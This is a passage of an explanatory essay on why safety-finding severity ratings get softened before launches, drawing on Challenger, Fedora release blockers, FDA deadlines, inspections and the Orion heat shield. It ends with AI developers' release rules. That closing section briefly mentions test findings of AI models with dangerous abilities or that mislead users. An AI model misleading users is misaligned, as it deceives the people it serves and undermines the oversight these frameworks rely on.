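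Many specialists shared the centre's view in 2017, so the attack does not prove that its ruling was unreasonable at the time. But the centre was deciding whether Harris's report met a definition, which left his main concern unanswered: how much damage an intruder could do after the first break-in. Harris said that Microsoft had nobody like an inspector general he could appeal to.

### Debian and Fedora negotiate in public

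Debian's volunteers can release a version without the faulty part, an option the shuttle programme lacked. If nobody fixes a release-critical bug, they can remove the package containing it from the coming version or delay the release, according to Debian's *Policies Overview*.

Debian also separates a bug's severity from whether it blocks a release. In March 2025 a developer lowered a disputed bug to "normal", arguing that the release team has the final say on which bugs are release-critical. Another developer replied in Debian's *Bug#1095791* (2025) that this treated two separate decisions as one. Debian's written policy determines which bugs are "serious", and the release team then uses "ignore" tags to mark the ones that won't block a particular release.

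Fedora, another free operating system, has a similar two-step rule. Testers, developers and release engineers first have to agree that a bug violates the written release criteria. They may then consider waiving it if someone proposed it as a blocker five days or fewer before the launch meeting, or if they cannot practically fix it in time. They must record their reasons, and a waived bug normally becomes a blocker for a later release.

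On 16 April 2026, Fedora 44 still had four accepted blockers. Nobody proposed waiving them all, and the group postponed the release, according to the log of Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026). A week later, members accepted a new blocker, an installer fault that let users make certain disk partitions too small. They noted that it had arrived very late and that they would probably waive it, and they did so 26 minutes later. They also waived a bug that only outside developers could fix, and approved the release.

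The log of that second meeting, Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026), has one bug number in the heading for the second waiver and a different one in the decision. A month later, only the number in the heading was on Fedora's blocker list for version 45, so even with public records, it is hard to be sure that the waived bug was carried forward.

Waivers are uncommon in the recent logs. Fedora (2025) waived at least one blocker for version 42 in April 2025, none for version 43 at the October launch meeting, and two for version 44. But these counts leave out bugs that members decided were not blockers.

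One such bug turned some laptops' screens black when users had to type the password for an encrypted disk. The group's vote on 16 April tied four to four, so it postponed the decision, and four days later it rejected the bug as a blocker. Fedora (2026) recorded that most users would never meet the problem and that workarounds existed, but also that members were worried because they saw no clear way to fix it. A difficult repair is a reason to waive a blocker, but here the difficulty contributed to the decision not to classify the bug as a blocker at all. Fedora's release criteria allow this to some extent, since the group may consider whether an attempted repair could cause worse problems when a bug affects only some users.

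Fedora's security rule forbids releasing with known flaws of "important" or higher impact that a later update cannot satisfactorily resolve. At the second April meeting, members learned that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 security problems of unstated severity. They assumed that at least one was important and treated the old version as a blocker. In October 2025, they had declined to block a release over a report that the login prompt did not appear on one model of laptop. The report lacked detail, which was part of the reason, and they were not worried enough to hold the release while they waited for more, according to Fedora's *F43 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2025). A browser flaw can affect far more people, which may justify the difference. It was also easier to be strict about Firefox because engineers had built a release candidate with the new version the day before.

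At the same October meeting, the group rejected a security flaw because members had concluded that nothing in Fedora's two main desktop versions used the vulnerable code. Other people can test that claim, which makes it a better reason than how worried the group was about a laptop.

Such records could show whether teams lower ratings more often as a release approaches, but research on rating changes is scarce. *Bug Priority Change Prediction* (2025) identified only two earlier studies of changes to priority, which is how soon a team should fix a bug and is related to severity but not the same. *Bug Priority Change* (2024) covered 32 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects and found that 8.3 percent of bugs had their priority changed. In 28 of the projects, the typical change came within days of the report, and about half of all changes came before anyone had started work on the bug.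 This suggests that many changes corrected a first guess. Higher priorities were more likely to change. The study did not measure how close each change was to a release.

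## Why do ratings soften, and does schedule pressure cause it?

Most of the cases so far involved a deadline, such as a shuttle due to fly within days, a drug awaiting approval or a release date. But organisations also have deadlines when they rate their findings correctly, so a softened rating just before a deadline is weak evidence that the deadline caused it. People who study these failures have three main explanations, which differ mostly on whether the people who chose the milder rating believed it was correct.

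### Habit, calculation or conflict of interest

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch and concluded that the people responsible had largely followed NASA's rules as they understood them. She called the process behind their decision normalization of deviance. Engineers find something the design did not allow, such as a burnt O-ring, decide after analysis that it is tolerable, and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they begin to expect that much damage, and they compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one instead of with the original design. Nobody thinks this is reckless. If Vaughan is right, ratings should soften gradually and fairly openly, even under little pressure to launch, and the people who soften them should sincerely believe the new ratings.

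Much of the evidence from Challenger fits. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe that the O-ring damage was critical. Letters from the time suggest that Marshall's managers thought the joints had ample margin as long as they passed the leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the final launch, had a reason to accept the earlier ones. Bench tests had shown that the second ring stayed in contact with the metal for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, and he called this his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

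A harsher explanation is that managers know about the danger and accept it to meet a date, save money or protect a reputation. Vaughan developed her account partly in reply to this view. If managers do this, ratings should soften most for findings that block a launch and most often just before a deadline, and managers should sound more worried in private than in official papers. The best support is the NASA administrator's admission about Starliner's reputation. Boeing's employees also deliberately presented MCAS as an addition to an older system to avoid scrutiny. But their emails suggest that they failed to raise its hazard rating after the redesign because they had misjudged the danger.

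The remaining explanation is that ratings depend on who pays and promotes the raters, and on who decides the rating. A product manager whose bonus depends on a release may honestly find the reassuring interpretation of a test more convincing. The company may also promote people who get products out, so that over the years the most optimistic raters gain authority over ratings. Neither effect requires bad faith or a deadline. This explanation predicts that two equally honest people will rate the same finding differently if different parties pay them, and experiments on auditors' pay have tested that prediction. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and those employees apparently never told the agency about the test pilot's slow reaction, although they may simply have thought the result unimportant.

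These explanations can all apply to one decision, as they seem to have done on the night before Challenger's launch.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

At a launch review, the people who want to fly normally have to show that flying is safe, so if engineers cannot tell whether a joint will hold, the shuttle stays on the ground. If the objectors instead have to show that flying is unsafe, the shuttle flies on the same evidence. Reversing the burden of proof is therefore enough to clear the launch without anyone changing a rating.

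On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol learned how cold the next morning would be. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest joints on earlier launches had been at 53°F. In a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions to look into. Lovingood thought they should inform the programme manager in Houston, but Reinartz decided against it.

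The main call began at about 8:45. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would be harder and slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the flight with joints at 53°F, he had found black grease between the rings of both boosters. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more gas had got past on the colder flight. He could not quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings sprang back into shape.

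Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice but added that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, did not accept Thiokol's reasoning. He pointed out that since 1982 NASA had justified flying with only one dependable seal in the joint, and he thought that seal would still work in the cold. The stricter rating of 1982 should have made people more cautious, but by 1986 Mulloy was judging a new danger by the justification for flying without a backup.

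Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they needed to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, and the booster programme manager, Joe Kilminster, read their reasons over the telephone from a handwritten note. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of the launch.

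Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. He said that in all their earlier dealings, Thiokol had needed to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the switch until several days later, although Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

No one could have met that standard, a point the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made to Boisjoly at the hearing. All six of the shuttle's field joints were cold the next morning and five held, so a claim that cold joints fail would have been wrong about five of them. Boisjoly could honestly say only that the cold took the joints outside the range in which anyone had seen them work. Under the normal rule, that would have been reason enough to wait.

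The events of that evening give some support to all three explanations. Mulloy complained that under Thiokol's temperature limit NASA might not be able to launch until April, which suggests the schedule was on his mind. Mason said such remarks made little difference to him, and he and Lund both remembered a calm, rational discussion. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. But Mulloy's reliance on the 1982 justification is what Vaughan would expect from somebody who had grown used to flying with a known fault. The testimony can't establish which of these mattered most. That would take a comparison in which only one of them varies, and everyone on the call faced the schedule, the customer and the history of the joint at once.

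### How a lucky escape affects judgement

Normalization of deviance depends on people treating a lucky escape as a success, which can be tested in experiments. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. In one experiment, everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group judged the risky choice more favourably, although they had, if anything, more reason to worry.

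Engineers may learn less from a safe return than they think. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. If the O-rings had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster on every flight, the shuttle would still have had a 38 percent chance of completing its first 24 missions safely (0.96^24). Its safe record was therefore compatible with a risk that no one at NASA would knowingly have accepted. The burn damage to the O-rings was more informative than the safe landings, and it suggested that the flights were dangerous.

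In a later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to underestimate the danger and take more risk the next time. Those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. The wording of a disposition could therefore affect how much risk people take later. In 1983 NASA closed its first foam anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, which made the problem sound like it was over. NASA could have described the same flight by noting that the foam had struck the heat shield and might strike a worse place next time.

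The participants in these experiments had no launch date to meet or employer to please, so ratings can evidently soften without either pressure. The experiments show less about how strong the effect is among dozens of specialists who argue over a finding for months and can correct or reinforce one another's mistakes.

### Drug reviews near a deadline

The FDA's review deadlines offer a way to study schedule pressure across hundreds of decisions. The agency has target dates for ruling on new drugs, tied to fees that companies pay. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3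 percent of the 216 approved at other times. A severe problem meant the drug left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

Severe problems occurred with 14 of the 97 drugs in the deadline group and 7 of the 216 in the other. The odds were therefore 14 to 83 and 7 to 209, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. With so few cases, the standard 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 2 to 13. The paper was later corrected, so even the odds ratio is only approximate.

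The FDA objected at once. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency released its own statistics, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among the deadline drugs but not enough to rule out chance. Carpenter's team rechecked its numbers and stood by the findings. Both sides found more withdrawals near the deadline, but with only 21 problem drugs in total, small differences in the data could decide whether the result was statistically significant. If four or five of the 14 drugs had belonged in the other group, the difference would no longer have been clear.

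Even a solid difference would leave the cause uncertain. Difficult applications take longer to review, so some drugs may have been approved near the deadline because their data were already troubling. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if there was any question about safety. That fairly describes the rules, which set a deadline for a decision, not an approval. But a reviewer who refuses a drug has to defend the refusal to a company that has spent years on it, so one who has doubts but no proof may find approval easier. Carpenter agreed that nobody could name a single drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

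### Inspectors at the end of a shift

Food inspections give a cleaner test, because the same inspector often visits the same kitchen at different times of day. In *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska and two American counties. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business, so the comparison isn't affected by some inspectors being stricter or some kitchens dirtier than others.

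Inspectors recorded 3.73 percent fewer violations for every hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also recorded 5.0 percent fewer when a visit might run past the usual end of their shift. They then worked at about the same pace but finished 4.3 percent sooner, so this second drop seems to have happened because they wanted to go home on time, not because they were tired. The inspectors had no stake in the restaurants, yet a small amount of schedule pressure changed what they recorded.

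It is less clear whether this happens with serious findings. Ibanez and Toffel separated critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, from lesser ones. When a visit might overrun, inspectors cited 6.3 percent fewer lesser violations. Critical violations fell by about 2.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error for that estimate runs from a drop of about 9 percent to a rise of 4 percent, so the effect on critical violations may be zero or as large as the effect on lesser ones. People may hold firm when the danger is real, which would be reassuring for launch reviews, but this result doesn't establish that they do.

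The same study also found an opposite effect, in which inspectors were stricter just after a bad visit. If a business had become noticeably worse since its previous inspection, they cited about 8 percent more violations at the next business they visited, even though it had different owners. So a rating depends partly on what the rater saw last, which fits the idea that a long run of safe flights makes people lenient.

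### Competition for customers who want to pass

Pressure from customers is easier to measure in car testing. In New York State, private garages do the official emissions tests, and most also sell repairs. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars.

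*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. A garage's pass rate rose by 0.07 percentage points for each additional competitor within about two city blocks. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect.

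The researchers did not watch anyone cheat, but two further results make it unlikely that garages in busy areas simply tested cleaner cars. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company, did not have higher pass rates when other stations were nearby. The effect was also limited to cars built before 2001, for which the rules gave mechanics more room to influence the result. A mechanic could clear an older car's fault codes and still complete the test with two of its self-checks unfinished, while newer cars could have only one.

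Individual greed is probably not the main reason, since garages almost always pay inspectors by the hour and undercover investigators have found few bribes. Inspectors who change jobs also tend to adopt the pass rate of their new garage. People with no direct gain therefore seem to adjust their judgement to suit their employer, which supports the explanation based on who pays and who decides.

A sharp cut-off also creates pressure to soften ratings. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. Owners might have repaired some of them, but are unlikely to have repaired so many at once. In Los Angeles, public health inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but restaurants display only the resulting letter grade. Makofske (2025),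 in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment*, describes a "dubious bunching" of scores at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. These inspectors work for the county and have no repair business to protect. They may dislike taking away an A over a single point, or owners may argue with them. A launch gate has the same kind of cut-off, since one step in severity decides whether a product ships.

Schedules and customers therefore change ratings in routine work, usually by a few percent or less. Nobody has measured the effect in launch reviews, where it could be larger or smaller. A shuttle manager was under far more pressure than a restaurant inspector who wants to get home, but also had more colleagues checking the work and far more to lose from a mistake.

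### Do accident reports prove too much?

Most of the detailed evidence about softened ratings comes from investigations of disasters, so it suffers from selection bias. Suppose a company lowers 1,000 ratings over ten years, and ten of those decisions lead to accidents. Investigators will find a lowered rating behind each accident, and anyone who reads only their reports will conclude that lowering a rating is extremely dangerous. The other 990 decisions did no harm, but no one investigates such decisions and few organisations count them.

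Waivers for Criticality 1 components preceded the shuttle programme's successful missions as well as Challenger's last, so the O-ring waiver alone is almost no evidence of whether NASA should have launched. GAO's count of lowered FDA inspection ratings is the best from any of these fields, but GAO did not track what happened to patients afterwards.

Hindsight adds to the difficulty, since people who know how an event turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee. The commission may have been too confident when it judged it "highly unlikely" that NASA's top managers would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. Headquarters had been briefed on the erosion in August 1985 and had not stopped the flights.

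This criticism applies much less to evidence that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. Thiokol's engineers recommended against a cold launch the evening before Challenger flew. The Boeing engineer who asked whether to raise the MCAS rating did so six years before the first crash. Linda Ham called the foam rationale "lousy" while Columbia was still in orbit. These documents prove that somebody saw the danger in time, but the danger may not have stood out. Investigators searched through many papers to find these documents, and the files of successful flights may contain equally worried messages about problems that turned out to be harmless.

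The studies of food inspections and car tests avoid this problem because they include every inspection in the data, nearly all of them uneventful, rather than starting from a disaster.

Reviewers can also judge a rating without knowing how the flight ended. The 1985 chart that called O-ring erosion acceptable because of "redundancy" contradicted NASA's own rating at the time, and it would have been just as wrong if every shuttle had landed safely. A downgrade that never causes an accident may still have been a bad decision, so the number of harmless downgrades would overstate the number of correct ones.

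## When is lowering a rating correct, and how can an unjustified one be recognised?

People usually set the first rating when they know least about a problem, and many err on the side of caution. A tester who doesn't yet know whether the pump would reject a second dose is right to enter "critical". Better evidence should therefore lower a fair number of ratings, even in an organisation with no interest in launching early. Refusing to lower them also has drawbacks. The pump company's delayed version may contain a repair for some other fault, and users will still have that fault until the release. Staff may also become reluctant to give a harsh rating if they learn that nobody can correct it later.

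Most downgrades may therefore be right, but a company can still let through more and more real dangers.

### Reviewing only the findings that block

Suppose a company has 200 findings, of which 40 are truly dangerous. Its reviewers judge each finding correctly 90 percent of the time, and a mistake in one review doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely. In the first review they block 36 of the dangerous findings and miss 4. They also block 16 of the 160 harmless ones. The company then reviews only the 52 blocking findings again, and one favourable result is enough to release a finding.

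The second group of reviewers is as good as the first. On average they correctly release 14.4 harmless findings and wrongly release 3.6 dangerous ones, so 80 percent of the downgrades are right. But the company has now cleared 7.6 of its 40 dangers instead of 4, and the share it misses has risen from 10 to 19 percent. If it keeps reviewing whatever still blocks the launch, the results get worse:

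| Round of re-review | Dangerous findings released | Harmless findings released | Downgrades that are right | Dangers missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 80% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 5% | 34% |

A dangerous finding stays blocked only if the reviewers judge it correctly every time. After the first review and k further rounds, the chance of that is 0.9^(k+1), so the company misses a share of the dangerous findings equal to 1 − 0.9^(k+1). By the second round, most of the harmless findings have been cleared, and the reviewers are mainly giving the dangerous ones another one-in-ten chance of release.

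Even the first round may not be worthwhile. It clears four harmless findings for every dangerous one, so it does net harm if missing a danger is more than four times as bad as a needless block, and missing a fault that could kill someone is far worse than that.

The company could also review the 148 findings it had cleared. It would catch 3.6 of the 4 dangers among them, as many as it let through by reviewing the blocked ones, but it would also block 14.4 more harmless findings. If the latest verdict always stood, the company would be back where it began, with 10 percent of dangers missed and 16 harmless findings blocked. But it would know which 36 findings the two reviews disagreed on. If a third review settled those 36, the company would miss only 2.8 percent of the dangers and block about 4.5 harmless findings. Another option, which takes fewer reviews, is to review only the blocked findings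 and require two favourable results before releasing one. The company would then miss 10.9 percent of the dangers and still free 13 of the 16 harmless findings.

All these figures assume that the two groups of reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same test report. If the second group repeats every mistake of the first, re-review clears no dangerous findings, but it clears no harmless ones either, and a second look at the findings already cleared catches none of the 4 dangerous ones.

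One mistake can also affect many findings at once. Suppose the second reviewers judge all 36 blocked dangers with the same new computer model, which has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rating them all as safe. The average number released is still 3.6, but the company has a nine-in-ten chance of releasing none and a one-in-ten chance of releasing all 36. It could have a clean record for years before it released them all. Asking several more experts would help little if they all relied on the same model.

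### Why category boundaries invite bargaining

Most findings fall somewhere between harmless and dangerous, so reviewers often place them on a risk matrix, a grid with a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity. Suppose the pump company blocks a release for any fault with at least a 1 percent yearly chance of injuring a user. Its engineers estimate the chance for one fault at 1.1 percent, but admit that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent. If someone persuades them to lower the estimate to 0.9 percent, the release can go ahead. A fault at 9 percent would still block the release after the same small reduction.

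People who want to launch gain most from disputing findings just above the threshold, and uncertainty in the measurement usually gives them a reasonable argument. They have no reason to bring up a fault measured at 0.9 percent whose true rate might be 1.1 percent.

The ratings can also be misleading. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating because they fall in the same cell. A matrix can even put two risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might split likelihood at 50 percent and harm at 50 points out of 100, and give its top rating only to risks that are high on both. It would then rate a 51 percent chance of 51 points of harm above a 49 percent chance of 100 points,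 although the expected harm is about 26 points for the first and 49 for the second.

The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's finding that a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the more likely hazards are also less severe. Many safety findings follow that pattern because minor faults are much more common than disasters.

Cox advised using risk matrices "with caution" and explaining the "embedded judgments", and Talbot, who writes about risk management, quotes this advice with approval. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. People can still bargain over numbers. Boeing, for example, met its target for MCAS with the help of a questionable factor of 1 in 1,000. But if the record contains the estimate and its range as well as the category, a later reader can see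 that 1.1 percent became 0.9 percent and ask why.

### Five questions to ask about a downgrade

An outsider who can't repeat the technical work can still ask how the new rating came about:

1. What is the new evidence? Without any, a downgrade is justified only if someone can point to a mistake in the original reasoning. Biocon had changed its factory before the FDA settled on a milder class, whereas Thiokol's reasons for closing the O-ring problem included tests it had not yet run.
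2. Would anyone have looked for this evidence if there had been no launch date? If not, it may still be sound, but the team has probably not looked as hard at the findings it already cleared.
3. Could the evidence have raised the rating? A retest of a failed drug batch, for example, can only release the batch or leave it blocked.
4. Who asked for the change? Curl's developers had good grounds when they asked for a lower score on a flaw in their own software, but a request from someone who stands to gain needs checking by someone who doesn't.
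5. Did anyone fix the criterion beforehand? People who choose a limit after seeing the result can put it wherever suits them.

The evidence matters most. A downgrade can be right even when the answers to the remaining questions look bad, because people can want a lower rating and still be correct to give it. Those questions mainly help an outsider decide how closely to examine the evidence.

### The Orion heat shield

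NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission in late 2022. Its heat shield was made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away in a controlled way. During the return, charred material cracked and broke off in more than 100 places, but the capsule landed safely. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) called the damage a "significant risk" to future crews. The same damage on a later flight could destroy the capsule, and the debris was large enough to have disabled a parachute.

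The inspector general recommended that NASA make sure it had a good understanding of the root cause before launching four astronauts on Artemis II, and NASA's managers agreed. Technicians had already finished installing that flight's heat shield on the capsule in June 2023, according to NASA (2023).

NASA (2024) presented its findings on 5 December 2024. On Artemis I, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then entered again, a technique called skip entry. Between the two dips the surface heated more slowly, but gas kept forming inside the Avcoat. Most of the material was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Engineers missed this before the flight because they had tested Avcoat at much higher heating rates, which produced a porous char that released the gas.

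The investigators examined about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests in eight campaigns, during which they reproduced the cracking. Some of the best evidence came from the damaged shield, where NASA reported that a few areas known to be permeable before the flight had neither cracked nor lost any char. NASA decided to keep the existing shield for Artemis II, change the re-entry path and make later shields more permeable. The new path was steeper and hotter, and left the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather, according to Fortune (2026). National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that Orion's manager expected some char loss, but less than on Artemis I.

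NASA left the heat shield as it was but changed the conditions it would face, which was more than relabelling the risk but less than a full repair. In another Artemis I fault, electronic circuit breakers opened 24 times without a documented command, which engineers blamed on radiation. They prepared software changes and workarounds, and the NASA Office of Inspector General recorded that the Orion programme had accepted the increased risk of flying without a permanent hardware fix.

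The best-known critic of the heat shield decision was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research engineer who had flown on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. NASA invited him to a meeting about the shield on 8 January 2026. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, written after the meeting, Camarda (2026) argued that NASA's main analysis tool could identify conditions in which small samples might crack, but could not predict how cracks would grow or when large pieces would break away. He also wrote that engineers had seen cracking in a 2019 test and dismissed it, and that the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first one.

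Camarda's most specific objection was about timing. He cited a NASA chart showing that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first period of heating, before the lull that NASA blamed for most of the damage. He concluded that a new path "would do little" to prevent a repeat. But by the same figures, more than half came off later, so NASA's explanation could still account for much of the damage. His criticism of the tool was harder to answer, because NASA could know why cracks start without knowing how far they will spread.

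NASA had plenty of new evidence, most of which it would have needed even without Artemis II, because later capsules need heat shields too. But the launch did influence which solution NASA studied. Because this shield was already installed, engineers had to ask whether it could fly, and Camarda says the programme didn't want the delay of removing it. NASA's decision to make later shields more permeable suggests that it would not have chosen this one if it had been starting again.

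The investigation could have gone against the launch, and it revealed that NASA's earlier tests had been misleading. But by Camarda's account, Jared Isaacman opened the January meeting by declaring the decision final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that two worried former astronauts appeared to accept the decision after meeting the engineers that month, but Camarda's document makes clear that he did not accept it.

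NASA does less well on who asked, because it wanted to fly and it both investigated its own heat shield and appointed the independent review team. That team, led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director who sits on NASA's safety advisory panel, agreed with NASA about the cause. Camarda complains that the team had no money for its own tests, that Hill ruled out dissenting opinions in the report, and that the public version was almost entirely blacked out. If he is right about the tests, the team's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any error in NASA's data could have misled both groups.

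Some people with less to gain also supported the flight. Francesco Panerai, an engineering professor who had worked on heat protection at NASA, thought the heat shield could fly "within acceptable risks", The Planetary Society reported. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, called it a "deviant heat shield" but backed the mission, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

The inspector general had set the standard seven months before NASA announced the cause, so NASA didn't invent it to fit its results. But the standard's wording, "well understood", was vague enough for NASA to say it had met the standard and for Camarda to deny it. The prediction of less char loss was easier to check. NASA's evidence made the decision defensible, although NASA gave outsiders little chance to check its reasoning before the flight.

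### What the safe landing showed

Experiments on near misses suggest that people easily mistake a lucky outcome for evidence of safety. Artemis II brought its four astronauts home safely on 10 April 2026, and Fortune's report that day included the heading "It paid off". Artemis I had also landed safely, but NASA still spent two years finding out what had gone wrong.

Before the flight, Scientific American quoted a critic who put the risk of heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50, and thought the mission would probably succeed. Those risks gave the shield an 80 to 98 percent chance of surviving. If someone had thought one in five and one in 50 equally likely and then learned only that the shield had survived, they should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50 to just 55 percent.

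The condition of the shield was much more informative. NASA (2026) reported minimal char loss in its first assessment that April, and in October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. Camarda had predicted that the new path would make little difference and that the less permeable shield would be more likely to break up, so the result strongly supports NASA's explanation. If the capsule had come back with another hundred damaged places, the crew might have been just as safe, but NASA's explanation would have looked wrong.

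The flight still can't show whether NASA was right to fly a crew on the new path before testing it without one. That depends on what its engineers knew in January 2026 and how much risk was acceptable. One flight can't distinguish a risk of one in 50 from one in 5,000, and future missions won't provide a direct answer either, because NASA is changing the Avcoat for later shields.

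## How do AI developers decide whether a finding blocks a release, and what has happened so far?

NASA investigated Orion's heat shield and also decided that it was fit to carry a crew. Likewise, at the companies that build the most capable AI models, the same management writes the rule for what blocks a release, runs the tests, rates the results and decides whether to release the model. Most findings are test results showing that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, or behaves badly, for instance by misleading users.

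### The rules at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a rule for deciding whether a safety finding blocks a release. Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can stop a release | Risks that the benefits do not justify, in the leaders' judgement | A High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | A "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case |
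| Who rates the finding | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | Staff; a Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards | The company's own evaluators |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Whether the rule can change before a release | Yes, with the board's approval | Yes, and a rival's release can be a reason | Yes, as the company learns more |

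Anthropic's older policy worked like an ordinary launch gate, but the current one mostly does not. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do at each threshold and what the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if no competitor is close behind, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, the company's leaders weigh the risks against the benefits.

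At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the role of severity owner. They approve each risk report and any release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, hear about the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve it only if the argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

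The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the company could change a threshold on the day of a launch.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its model releases. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes a shorter analysis.

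OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The 2025 framework did not name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different people now look after biological and cyber risks.

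OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a finding may matter under only one of them.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, the company must write a safety case, which argues that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must accept the safety case before the model goes on general release. The company's framework describes that body only in general terms, so outsiders cannot easily tell who could overrule it.

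Anthropic provided an early example of a developer changing rules it had failed to meet. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had not designed its tests in one area to show the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. The new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and the company published the shortfalls along with the changes. But a developer could always appear compliant by loosening every rule it fails to meet.

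### Anthropic narrows its security standard

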